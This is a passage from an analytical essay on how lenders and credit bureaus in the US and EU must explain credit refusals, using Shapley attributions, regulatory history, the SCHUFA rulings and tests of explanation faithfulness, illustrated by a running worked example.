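The last step is to word the reasons, and lenders have long relied on stock phrases for this. FICO (2013), which produces the best-known American credit scores, gave lenders lists of numbered reason codes with a matching statement for each, and advised them to consult FICO and their lawyers before changing the wording. Standard wording protects applicants from evasive letters, but it can give them very little information. Under the official comment, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, because the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

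The applicant's letter could therefore consist of "card balances, length of credit history, income". She would not learn what the bank compared her with, how far she was from passing, or that her card use counted for more because her history was short. She also would not learn that a fifth year of history would remove the penalty and raise her score by 65 points in total.

Some of this loss is reasonable, since few applicants want a table of Shapley values. But a short letter could still include the comparison group and the direction of each factor in one more sentence, and the regulation does not prevent a lender from adding them.

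### Why lending is the best case for attributions

The strongest argument for using attributions here is that the notice has to state explanatory reasons. Regulation B requires the lender to report which factors counted in the decision. The ban on discrimination and the agencies that supervise banks deal with whether those factors should have counted. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must list it in the letter, even if she thinks it absurd to judge a borrower that way. An attribution that correctly identifies the car's age therefore supplies what the notice requires, without having to justify the lender's use of it.

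The law settles one technical dispute about Shapley values, which is whether to use the marginal or the conditional method. The marginal method fits the regulation better, because a lender's reasons may relate only to factors its system actually scored. The conditional method can attribute part of the effect of an applicant's short credit history to her age even if the system did not score age, and the lender could not name age as a reason on that basis. ECOA does permit lenders to consider age in certain scoring systems, so a 22-year-old can lawfully lose points for being young, and the rejection letter might then have to include age.

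Regulators also accepted comparing an applicant's factor scores with an average long before SHAP existed. A lender that replaces a table of points with a neural network could fairly say that SHAP is a more general version of a method it was already allowed to use.

The main difficulty with that argument is that an attribution may not accurately describe what a neural network does, whereas anyone can check the contributions in a table of points by hand. Shanklin and colleagues read both the regulation and the purposes of the Act as requiring faithful explanations, but they also show that existing tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB similarly warned lenders that explanations computed after the decision only approximate the model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for some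 models.

Another objection is that the factors in a score are not always the main reason for a refusal. Suppose the bank's managers became nervous about the economy last month and raised the pass mark from 300 to 450. The applicant would have got the loan before the change with the same finances. Most people would call the new pass mark the reason she was refused, but the notice would still list her card balance, history and income, because the reasons must relate to the factors scored.

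Such a list may also do a poor job of exposing discrimination. It would have exposed the Finnish lender, which gave points for gender and mother tongue, because the letter would have had to name them. It works less well when a lawful input stands in for a forbidden one. An applicant who reads "rental history" cannot tell whether rental records count against Black applicants more often than white ones, or whether the bank could have predicted default just as well without them. To find out, someone would have to compare many applicants.

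These last two objections are mostly to how little the law requires, and a better attribution would not answer them. An accurate attribution does supply the "reasons" that Regulation B requires in the notice, although they are reasons in a weaker sense than the applicant may have had in mind.

### The federal rules in December 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars applying the duty to algorithms, in May 2022 and September 2023. The first told lenders that they could not excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying their technology was too complicated to understand. The second dealt with the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms. According to American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence*, the bureau considered reasons unlawful if they were "overly broad, vague" or otherwise failed to inform the applicant. In one of the bureau's examples,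 reported by DS News, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of how they had been spending would probably have to identify the specific behaviour, since "purchasing history" is too general.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It withdrew 67 documents that day in a single notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), mainly because its new policy was to avoid issuing guidance. The bureau did not dispute the documents' conclusions in the notice. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau also wrote there that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

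The National Consumer Law Center argues that the reasoning in the circulars remains valuable. This seems legally right, because the circulars interpreted a duty that Congress and Regulation B had already imposed, and the official comments contain no exception for complicated models. But lenders no longer have a clear warning that the agency would act on this interpretation, or the examples showing how specific a reason had to be.

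The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, in a rule published on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for disadvantaged groups. It also eliminates liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without a legitimate business justification. A second rule narrows the data lenders must collect on small-business loans (KPMG, 2026). Neither rule covered the duty to send notices, and in August 2026 the CFPB was still publishing the comment on accurate reasons.

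The end of disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes rejection notices less useful. Suppose an applicant learns from her notice that her rental history counted against her, and a civil rights group then shows that lenders' use of rental history excludes far more Black applicants than necessary. She could have based a claim on that finding under the old regulation, but under the new one she would need evidence that the lender treated people differently because of race. An attribution showing that rental history lowered her score would not provide that evidence.

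Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued the CFPB over the rule in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Their suit concerns the same three changes, not the notices. The National Consumer Law Center, one of the two organisations representing them, also describes a separate case in the District of Columbia to have the rule vacated. If either challenge restores disparate-impact liability, applicants will again be able to do more with an accurate list of factors.

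Federal Reserve officials differ in how much they worry about lenders' models. In a July 2023 speech, Michael Barr, the Board's vice chair for supervision, said that the risk of discrimination grows when a model is opaque. He defined explainability as how well the bank can understand how its data inform credit decisions (Federal Reserve Board, 2023). This differs from the notice requirement, because a bank could understand its model thoroughly and still send a rejected applicant a letter that explains very little.

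Barr has since left the supervision post but remains a governor. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (November 2026) reported his warning that the rent and employment records lenders use can act as proxies for unlawful discrimination. The article added that a borrower refused over her rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied it. Barr's successor in the supervision post, Michelle Bowman, has been more permissive. Campbell's *Fed's Bowman* (2026) reports that she thinks banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technologies.

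### What the states have added

States can enforce their own consumer and discrimination laws against lenders, as Massachusetts did before the federal retreat was complete. In July 2025 its Attorney General, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. She alleged that one of Earnest's models put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate of borrowers from each applicant's college. Earnest had also automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card, the American permit for permanent residence. The company settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to test its models for unfair outcomes.

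The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest's notices had failed to give some applicants the accurate principal reasons for refusal. Under the federal comment, a lender that automatically refuses someone over a single factor must disclose that factor, so explaining a refusal under the green card rule requires no attribution program. With the college default rates, applicants could have learned from an attribution that their college had counted against them, but the Attorney General's complaint was that Earnest had not tested how the model affected whole groups of applicants.

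Colorado's amended AI act focuses more on data than on reasons. The original 2024 act would have required companies to state the principal reasons for adverse decisions in lending, employment, housing and other fields, but the legislature amended it before its main duties took effect. The new version applies from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) lists the main requirements for banks. They must clearly disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show rejected customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The list does not include giving reasons, but federal law already requires lenders to do so for loans.

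The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules for the act. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. The act could therefore cover decisions about people who already have a loan, such as whether to lower a struggling borrower's monthly payments.

Colorado's approach might help the applicant with a stranger's record in her file more than a list of reasons would. If the stranger's missed payment was the fifth most important factor, a notice that named only "card balances" and "income" could leave her unaware of it. If the bank had to show her all the data, she would see the missed payment and could ask for a correction. But if every entry were accurate, she would still need the notice to learn which ones had mattered.

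## What must a lender or credit bureau in the European Union explain?

An American lender must give a rejected applicant its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. In the European Union, borrowers have relied mainly on a general law on personal data, the GDPR. From 20 November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 also requires a lender to tell a rejected consumer if it assessed her by automated means. She has to ask for any further explanation, and three EU laws may entitle her to one.

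| Provision | Who must explain | What triggers the duty | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever takes the automated decision, which can include a credit bureau | A computer alone takes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The logic involved, its significance and the likely consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
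| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | A decision with similar effects relies on a high-risk AI system, and the person thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The GDPR's duty to explain depends on Article 22, which restricts decisions made by a computer alone. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that the regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A bank is not exempt if a clerk approves every score without reading it, because regulators require meaningful human involvement.

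If the bank in the running example automatically refuses everyone who scores below 450, the applicant can invoke the GDPR. If a loan officer genuinely weighs each case and treats the score as one factor, the applicant probably can't invoke the GDPR against the bank. The directive would still cover her, because it requires only that the assessment involve automated processing. It also lets her express her views to the lender and ask for a review. But it binds lenders, so it doesn't give her a right to an explanation from the credit bureau.

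Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring the grounds of a decision. It calls for an explanation of the "main elements of the decision taken", which would naturally include the bank's cut-off as well as the score. However, the article applies only where EU law does not otherwise provide the right, so Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that it leaves credit scoring to the directive. That seems right for consumer loans. But a self-employed builder who borrows to buy a van is not a consumer, and might need Article 86 if a loan officer's involvement put the refusal outside the GDPR. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, but amendments in 2026 changed the timetable for high-risk systems, so the builder would first have to check whether the article already applied.

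### When a score counts as a decision

Many European lenders buy scores from a credit bureau. The best-known bureau in Germany is SCHUFA, which also supplies phone companies and online shops. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how banks used to tell customers that SCHUFA's score was to blame, while SCHUFA told them that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

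In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. Banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The case arose after a lender refused a woman a loan and she asked SCHUFA, the credit bureau, about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but would not reveal the weights.

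The Court was worried about a gap in legal protection, according to slides by the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024). If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would owe no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it does not know how the bureau calculates its scores. The ruling places the duty on the bureau, which has this information, but the bureau may not know the cut-off used in the "decision" it must explain.

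The ruling left open how a person could show that a lender had relied on the score. The slides record a dispute over whether the person needs to show this at all. The EU's board of data protection authorities thought that people could ask about the logic of any profiling. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, rejected that view in several rulings, most recently on 11 June 2026.

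In that case, a mail-order company looked up a consumer's score in 2019. It used such scores to decide whether customers could pay by instalments or on invoice, and a low score could lead to an automatic refusal. A lower court ruled that this obliged the credit bureau to explain the score. The bureau objected that nobody had identified a decision that the score might have influenced "somehow, somewhere, sometime". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed that a mere possibility was not enough and annulled the ruling. It held that the lower court should have established whether the company had made a particular decision about this consumer, whether the score had guided that decision, and how the decision had affected the consumer.

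Germany's Federal Court of Justice set the same condition in four SCHUFA judgments on 21 October 2026, but made it much easier to meet. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a claimant needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a company her score and that the company, or one connected with it, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA produces evidence that it was not. Six German appeal courts had required more. SCHUFA's side pointed out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the court replied that this duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice.

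In effect, the court presumes an explanatory reason for the refusal. That is fair to the claimant, who can't see how the bank decided, and it gives the bureau an incentive to ask the bank why it refused. But the presumption can be wrong. If a loan officer rejected the applicant over a missed payment without looking at her score, the bureau might have to explain a score that made no difference.

Hubrig welcomes the presumption but criticises the condition behind it, arguing that people should be able to examine a scoring system before it excludes them and that the court has reduced a right of self-determination to a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The criticism is reasonable for anyone planning to apply for a loan, but the condition restricts only the explanation. Article 15 also entitles people to see the data an organisation holds on them, even if no one has refused them anything. An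 applicant could therefore find a stranger's missed payment in her file before any refusal, although the GDPR would not then entitle her to learn how much it had lowered her score.

### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice addressed what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the bureau had reached its result.

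The Court held that the bureau must explain, concisely and in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to obtain the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. It linked the explanation to the right to contest an automated decision, which a person can hardly use without knowing how the decision was made.

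The German judgments describe a letter that SCHUFA sent one claimant in October 2023, with a table of the scores about him that it had supplied to its customers over the previous year. Each score came with a probability that he would meet his obligations and a risk rating for each type of data, on a scale from "++" down to minus signs. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the types included past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, current use of credit and the length of the credit history. For enquiries from one bank, the stated probabilities ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and SCHUFA did not explain the variation in its letter.

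The Federal Court of Justice held that such a letter is not enough if a score was decisive. SCHUFA must explain the criteria it uses to reach each rating and how it weighs the different types of data. It must also address obvious questions, such as why the same person received widely differing scores. It does not have to disclose a complex formula or every step of the calculation.

If a bureau used the running example's scoring rule, it could probably meet this standard in a few sentences. It could tell the applicant whether each factor raises or lowers her score and by roughly how much, and mention the extra penalty for combining heavy card use with a short history. She could then see why those two weaknesses together had lowered her score so much.

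SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals, because the Higher Regional Court of Dresden had ordered it to explain the scores without checking whether they had affected anyone. The Dresden court must now check each score separately and also look into the "base score", which was 20.22 per cent for this claimant. SCHUFA says it calculates this figure only to inform the person concerned and never sends it to companies. If that is true, nobody could have relied on the base score to refuse him, and the GDPR would not entitle him to an explanation of it.

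The claimants also have to reword their requests to know which criteria influenced the score "most strongly" and how meaningful the score was, because the Federal Court found both phrases too vague for a court order. The court added that the GDPR does not entitle people to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. A claimant can therefore learn how the model scored him but not how well it predicts, although accuracy is a large part of any argument that a lender was right to rely on it.

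### How close this comes to an attribution

SCHUFA's row of plus and minus signs was already a rough attribution, since it rated each type of data without giving an exact amount. Replacing the signs with Shapley values would have given the claimant the amounts, which are part of what the court meant by weight, but not the criteria. No one can tell from "History −60" whether the bureau considers four years too short or objects to something that happened during them.

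A single set of attributions also would not explain why two of a person's scores differ. A bureau could explain the difference by using one set of the person's data as the baseline for the other, but only if both scores came from the same model. SCHUFA had many models, and Blasek (2025) reports that it used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores. When the scores come from different models, the bureau has to explain why it treats the same facts differently for a bank and an online shop.

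LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerns an earlier case, in which a woman applied to several banks for loans of around 3,000 euros and was refused each time, with some refusals mentioning her poor SCHUFA score. The regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, ordered SCHUFA to list the data behind each score and to state what the score would have been without each item, which is very close to an attribution. The court based this order on the Court of Justice's suggestion about different data.

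The order is easy to follow when the item is an entry in a file. If the applicant's file contains a stranger's missed payment, she needs the score without that entry to show that the mistake mattered. The order is harder to apply to income or the length of a credit history, because the bureau would have to replace these with a baseline value. Under the bank's rule, which gives her 300 points, the results depend heavily on the baseline the bureau chooses.

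| Item left out | Score with zero in its place | Score with the average applicant's value in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 180 | 340 |
| Card use | 540 | 420 |
| History | 280 | 390 |

Her income and history seem to have helped her if the baseline is zeros, but hurt her if the baseline is averages. This is because replacing them with zeros would have lowered her score, while replacing them with averages would have raised it. The order does not specify a baseline, so a bureau could comply with either.

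Unlike Shapley values, this method can count the same penalty twice. Leaving out the items one at a time raises her score by 40, 120 and 90 points, a total of 250, although she is only 190 points below the average applicant. The difference arises because the 60-point penalty disappears whether the bureau replaces her card use or her history with the average. Shapley values split that penalty between the two items. But the Bayreuth figure for card use is more useful in practice, because it is the number of points she would gain by reducing her card use to the average.

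The court anticipated another problem with leaving out items one at a time. Suppose a rule takes 50 points off anyone with at least one missed payment, and a file contains two. Deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so testing each separately would make it seem that neither mattered. The court told SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference individually and state the score without the whole group.

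Its main argument for this kind of explanation was that it would help people avoid behaviour that counts against them. This argument concerns recourse, whereas the Court of Justice had been concerned with contesting a decision. The Bayreuth figures would help the woman challenge a false entry, but they would not help her argue that SCHUFA had given a true entry too much weight, because they include no reason for the weight.

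The court also awarded her 3,000 euros in damages. It thought the banks might well have refused her even if SCHUFA had followed the law, but that she had suffered from not knowing which of her data counted against her or what she should do about it. On this view, an explanation matters to a person even if it would not have got her a loan.

### Trade secrets

Credit bureaus have long resisted such explanations by arguing that their methods are trade secrets. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in 2014 that SCHUFA could keep its algorithms and the weights of its inputs secret, according to LG Bayreuth, although people could still check their data.

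After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company can no longer withhold part of an explanation simply by claiming secrecy. It must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. The Federal Court of Justice applied the same principle to the weighting of data types in its 2026 judgments. SCHUFA cannot refuse simply by asserting that an explanation would reveal its method, but it can still ask a judge to protect particular details.

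This seems a sensible compromise, because the secrets worth protecting differ from model to model. LG Bayreuth thought that outsiders could not rebuild SCHUFA's system from the scores it had ordered the bureau to disclose, but that is too optimistic for a simple table of points. An applicant who learned that her score would have been 180 instead of 300 if she had no income could divide the 120 points by her income of 30,000 euros and guess that the rule awards 4 points per thousand. A competitor with a few dozen such letters could probably work out most of the table. A large neural network would be much harder to reconstruct this way, because an input's effect can depend on all the others.

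The court's other, stronger argument is that SCHUFA's market position probably depends less on its software than on the many companies that regularly report data to it. A competitor that copied the weights would still lack the data. SCHUFA told the court that it intended to give people similar information in future, and in 2026 it began moving to a new score with twelve published criteria.

A judge who examines a secret model in private can check whether the bureau's explanation is accurate. But the claimant can't respond to a model she hasn't seen, so she relies on the judge to notice what is wrong with it. This may not matter much in a dispute over a false entry, but if the dispute is about whether one of the model's weights is reasonable, she loses the chance to argue the main point.

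### General weights or the grounds for one case

Researchers distinguish global explanations, which describe how a model works in general, from local ones, which concern a single case. Lawyers are similarly divided over what the "logic involved" in an automated decision means. On the narrow reading, a company has to describe its general method and perhaps the main weights, while the broad reading requires it to explain how it arrived at the particular person's result.

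In the SCHUFA cases, German courts have called for both general and individual explanations. The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed one claimant's request for an explanation. On appeal, the Dresden court ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the most influential criteria, which could largely be the same for everyone. The regional court in Bayreuth wanted recalculated scores for one woman's data. The Federal Court of Justice took a position between these two. It allows the criteria and weights to be general, but SCHUFA must relate them to the ratings it gave the claimant and explain oddities in his scores.

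The Court of Justice's wording supports the broad reading. A bureau can't explain the principles "actually applied" to reach a specific result by giving every customer the same general description. The GDPR's recital 71, which is not binding, also mentions an explanation "of the decision reached". To contest a refusal, a customer needs to know what happened in her own case.

When a credit score comes from a table of points, the two readings require nearly the same explanation, because someone who knows the points can apply them to her own figures. With a neural network, the required explanations can differ. The effect of card use can change with every other input, so there may be no single weight for it, and an average weight for all customers may be badly wrong for one of them. A bureau that uses such a model would have to explain individual cases to give people accurate information.

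But the broad reading does not always give a person more to argue with. If the applicant learns that the bank penalises heavy card use by everyone with less than five years of history, she can object that the rule is unfair to young people and ask whether the bank applies it consistently. "Card use −90" describes only her case, whereas the rule also covers other customers, which makes it closer to the reasons that courts and public bodies give. She is best off with both, and the Federal Court's combination of criteria, weights and unusual features of the individual case comes reasonably close to providing them.

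Górski defends a still broader reading, under which the explanation must include a legal justification. Neither the Court of Justice nor the Federal Court of Justice has required one. A bureau can satisfy both courts by accurately explaining a weighting, even if it has no good argument for it.

### Germany's new scoring law

Since 20 November 2026, a new section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has regulated scoring directly and given people another way to get an explanation. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the consumer federation vzbv, describes the section as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring.

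The version in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) requires anyone who creates such scores to tell a person, on request, which of her data and which criteria they used. They must also disclose the weights of the most influential criteria, how meaningful her score is, and who received it. Under this wording, she can ask even if she has not been refused anything. If courts apply it as written, it largely resolves Hubrig's complaint for German credit scores, although the stricter condition still applies to other automated decisions under the GDPR, such as the rejection of a job application.

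Two of these duties use almost the same words that the Federal Court of Justice found too vague in October. A statute can use such general wording because courts can work out the details, whereas a bailiff has to know exactly what a court order requires. But claimants will still have to decide how many criteria count as the most influential, and bureaus may prefer a low number.

A bureau must explain how meaningful a score is, as well as how it calculated the score. The committee suggests that bureaus could report a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a scoring model ranks people who default below people who repay. A value of 0 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. This would give a customer some evidence about whether a bank should rely on the model, but the figure is the same for everyone the model scores, so she could not use it to judge how reliable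 her own score was. The committee also wants bureaus to compare each person's score with those of other parts of the population.

Section 37a also bars bureaus from basing a score on age, gender, names, addresses, social media data or payments into and out of bank accounts, and they must be able to show by a recognised statistical method that the data they do use are relevant. These rules would prohibit three of the four characteristics the Finnish lender awarded points for (place of residence, gender and age). An attribution could be evidence of a violation, because any points for a person's address would show that the bureau had used it. It would be less useful if the bureau used a lawful input as a proxy for the address.

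Finally, the section gives people the right to contest a decision based on a score, give their view and have a human decide. The committee expects about 20,000 challenges a year and allows 15 minutes of staff time for each, including gathering the data and writing the reply. That may be enough time to remove a missed payment that belongs to someone else, but it is unlikely to be enough to reconsider how much a missed payment should count.

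## How is the quality of an explanation tested?

An explanation is of little use to a refused customer unless it is accurate and she can act on it. Researchers test its accuracy by comparing it with the model, and its usefulness by showing it to people. Fresz and colleagues list twelve properties a tester might look for. For example, identical inputs should get identical explanations, small changes in the inputs should change the explanation only slightly, and the explanation should be short enough to take in. They report no consensus on how best to measure these properties, and they decline to recommend particular tests because existing ones can contradict each other.

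Most of the testing literature concerns faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation represents what the model does in a given case. An unfaithful explanation, even a clear and stable one, would lead the applicant to argue about the wrong thing.

### Three measures of faithfulness

A program can test faithfulness by changing a person's inputs and checking whether the model responds as the explanation implies. For any set of inputs, let *s* be the average applicant's score, 490, minus the score the model gives those inputs. The applicant's own inputs, *x*, score 300, so *s*(*x*) is 190. A higher *s* means more support for refusing her.

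Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures how badly the attributions predict such changes:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^{2}\Bigr]$$

Here φ is the list of attributions and *I* is a change to the inputs. The term φ<sup>⊤</sup>*I* is the drop in *s* that the attributions predict, and the inner square bracket is the actual drop. The formula squares the difference between the two drops and averages it over all the changes the tester tries, so a lower value is better.

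Suppose the tester replaces one of her inputs at a time with the average applicant's value, and counts each replacement as a change of one unit. Her shortfall drops by 40 points when income is replaced, 120 for card use and 90 for history. The Shapley values predict drops of 40, 90 and 60, so the errors are 0, 30 and 30 and the infidelity is (0 + 900 + 900)/3 = 600. The figures from leaving out one item at a time, which the Bayreuth court ordered SCHUFA to supply, match the drops exactly, so their infidelity is 0.

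If the tester replaces all three inputs at once, the ranking reverses. The Shapley values add up to 190, the true gap, so they score 0. The one-at-a-time figures add up to 250, 60 too high, so they score 60 squared, or 3,600. Either explanation can therefore score better on infidelity, depending on which changes the tester tries.

In 2020 DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for a different kind of explanation, a list of reasons *R* with no numbers attached:

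$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

In the formula for sufficiency, *x*<sup>*R*</sup> keeps only the listed inputs. A low value is good because it means those inputs are enough to produce most of the result. In the formula for comprehensiveness, *x*<sup>∖*R*</sup> removes the listed inputs. A high value is good because it means the result depends on them. DeYoung and colleagues designed both measures for text, from which a program can delete words. The bank's rule needs a value for every input, so in this example the average applicant's value replaces each one the test removes.

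Suppose the bank's letter may name only one reason.

| Reason named | Shortfall with only this input from the applicant | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Shortfall with this input removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 150 | 150 | 40 |
| Card use | 60 | 130 | 70 | 120 |
| History | 30 | 160 | 100 | 90 |

Card use does best on both measures. Income does better than history on sufficiency (150 against 160), while history does better on comprehensiveness (90 against 40). A short history by itself lowers her score by only 30 points, which is less than her income does. But combined with her heavy card use, it also triggers the 60-point penalty, so removing it from her application raises her score more than removing her income would.

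Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three measures can conflict in this way. They construct a model with four yes-or-no inputs and three sets of attributions for the same output, each ranking first on a different measure. The model is fairly ordinary, since switching an input on never lowers its score.

### What does an explanation claim?

The same paper, from November 2026, offers a way to understand such conflicts by breaking each measure into three parts: the comparisons it makes between the real case and altered ones, the standard for judging the model's response to each, and the method for combining these judgments into a single number. The paper rewrites eight existing measures in this form and checks that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Five of the eight measures are in the table.

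| Measure | How it alters the case | What it rewards | How it combines the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a set the tester chooses | Attributions that predict the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Sets random groups of inputs to a baseline | Larger attributions for groups that move the score more | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the listed inputs | A large fall in the score | One comparison |
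| Sufficiency | Removes everything else | A score that stays high | One comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Adds noise to inputs outside the top few | A score that hardly moves | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues think comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict because they test different claims, not because researchers disagree about what faithfulness is or because of measurement error. Everyone agrees that an explanation must make a true claim about the model's behaviour, but an explanation such as "history" does not specify its claim. It could mean that the refusal depended on her short history, which comprehensiveness tests, or that a short history was enough to cause the refusal, which sufficiency tests. Both measures can therefore be right. A tester must decide what the explanation is supposed to assert, which depends on what it is for.

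This is convincing for the measures in the table, but they agree partly because of how the authors chose them. The framework admits only tests that keep the model fixed and compare its scores on different inputs. It leaves out a procedure that removes inputs and retrains the model, and it cannot accommodate the view that an explanation must match the model's internal calculations. The authors limit their conclusion accordingly.

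The framework also leaves open whether the altered cases are realistic. Most of these measures, like the Shapley calculation, run the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. If a test uses the same combinations as the explanation, their results can match even when both are wrong about real applicants.

### How one bank would choose its reasons

To see how far a practical setting can narrow the choice, Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure for writing adverse action notices. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed it in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors and uses baseline Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile among those factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

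The bank researchers' procedure for producing explanations also implies a standard for judging them. Among notices that name the same number of factors, it always picks the one whose factors have the highest average Shapley value. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is the same as picking the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation. This test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and measures how strongly the improvement in her score correlates with the share of the notice's reasons that each group contains.

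The running example can serve as a check, with the average approved applicant as the reference. For notices that name a single reason, the correlations are 0.57 for income, 0.20 for card use and 0.13 for history. The corresponding Shapley values of 100, 75 and 70 points are in the same order, and the gaps between them are in the same proportion.

The law supports some of the choices built into this test. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving her, so it makes sense to compare her with approved applicants. The official comment on Regulation B also lists applicants at or slightly above the pass mark as one permitted comparison group. Shanklin and colleagues add that a notice should teach people where they fell short, which favours a reference close to the pass mark over a very strong applicant. The bank's procedure allows a reference near the pass mark, but its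 published illustration sets every input to a favourable value at the 75th percentile.

The purpose of the notice favours a reference near the pass mark, but the comment does not require one. It also permits a comparison with the average of all applicants.

There is no settled way to treat joint effects. Suppose a short history and heavy card use together add 4 points to a model's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card balance alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit bureau had recorded that balance wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

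Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a bank needs an argument for how it splits joint effects, which the mathematics of the Shapley value does not supply. They do not recommend that lenders rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone. That method fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any weight. They leave the rest of the test, including its use of a correlation, for later work.

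The bank's approach seems hardest to defend when the notice is meant to help people find errors. A person checking her file for mistakes wants to know which single entry, if wrong, would have mattered most. A lender could therefore add the entry that has the largest effect when changed alone, whenever the Shapley ranking leaves it out.

### Why it matters who picks the method

With a choice of three references, the bank could put any one of the applicant's three inputs first.

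| Compared with | Income | Card use | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | −40 | −90 | −60 |
| Applicants who barely passed | −60 | −24 | −70 |
| The average approved applicant | −100 | −75 | −70 |

If the bank expected complaints that its penalty for short histories was unfair to young people, it could choose the bottom row and give "income" as its only reason. The reason would be true, and the applicant would have little to dispute.

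*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) addresses this problem. A context is adversarial when the provider and the recipient of an explanation have conflicting interests. Shanklin and colleagues cite the paper for the point that ambiguity in these explanations lets a provider select ones that are difficult to contest. The provider can do this without lying or tampering with anything, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

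A dishonest provider could build a deceptive model like the one Kumar and colleagues described, which discriminates only against realistic applicants. A faithfulness test that used the same artificial combinations as the explanation program would probably pass the resulting explanations. Fresz and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Zhou and Joachims as showing that explanations can be used maliciously. They also cite legal scholars who hold that proper scrutiny requires disclosure of the model itself, because whoever prepares an explanation can shape it.

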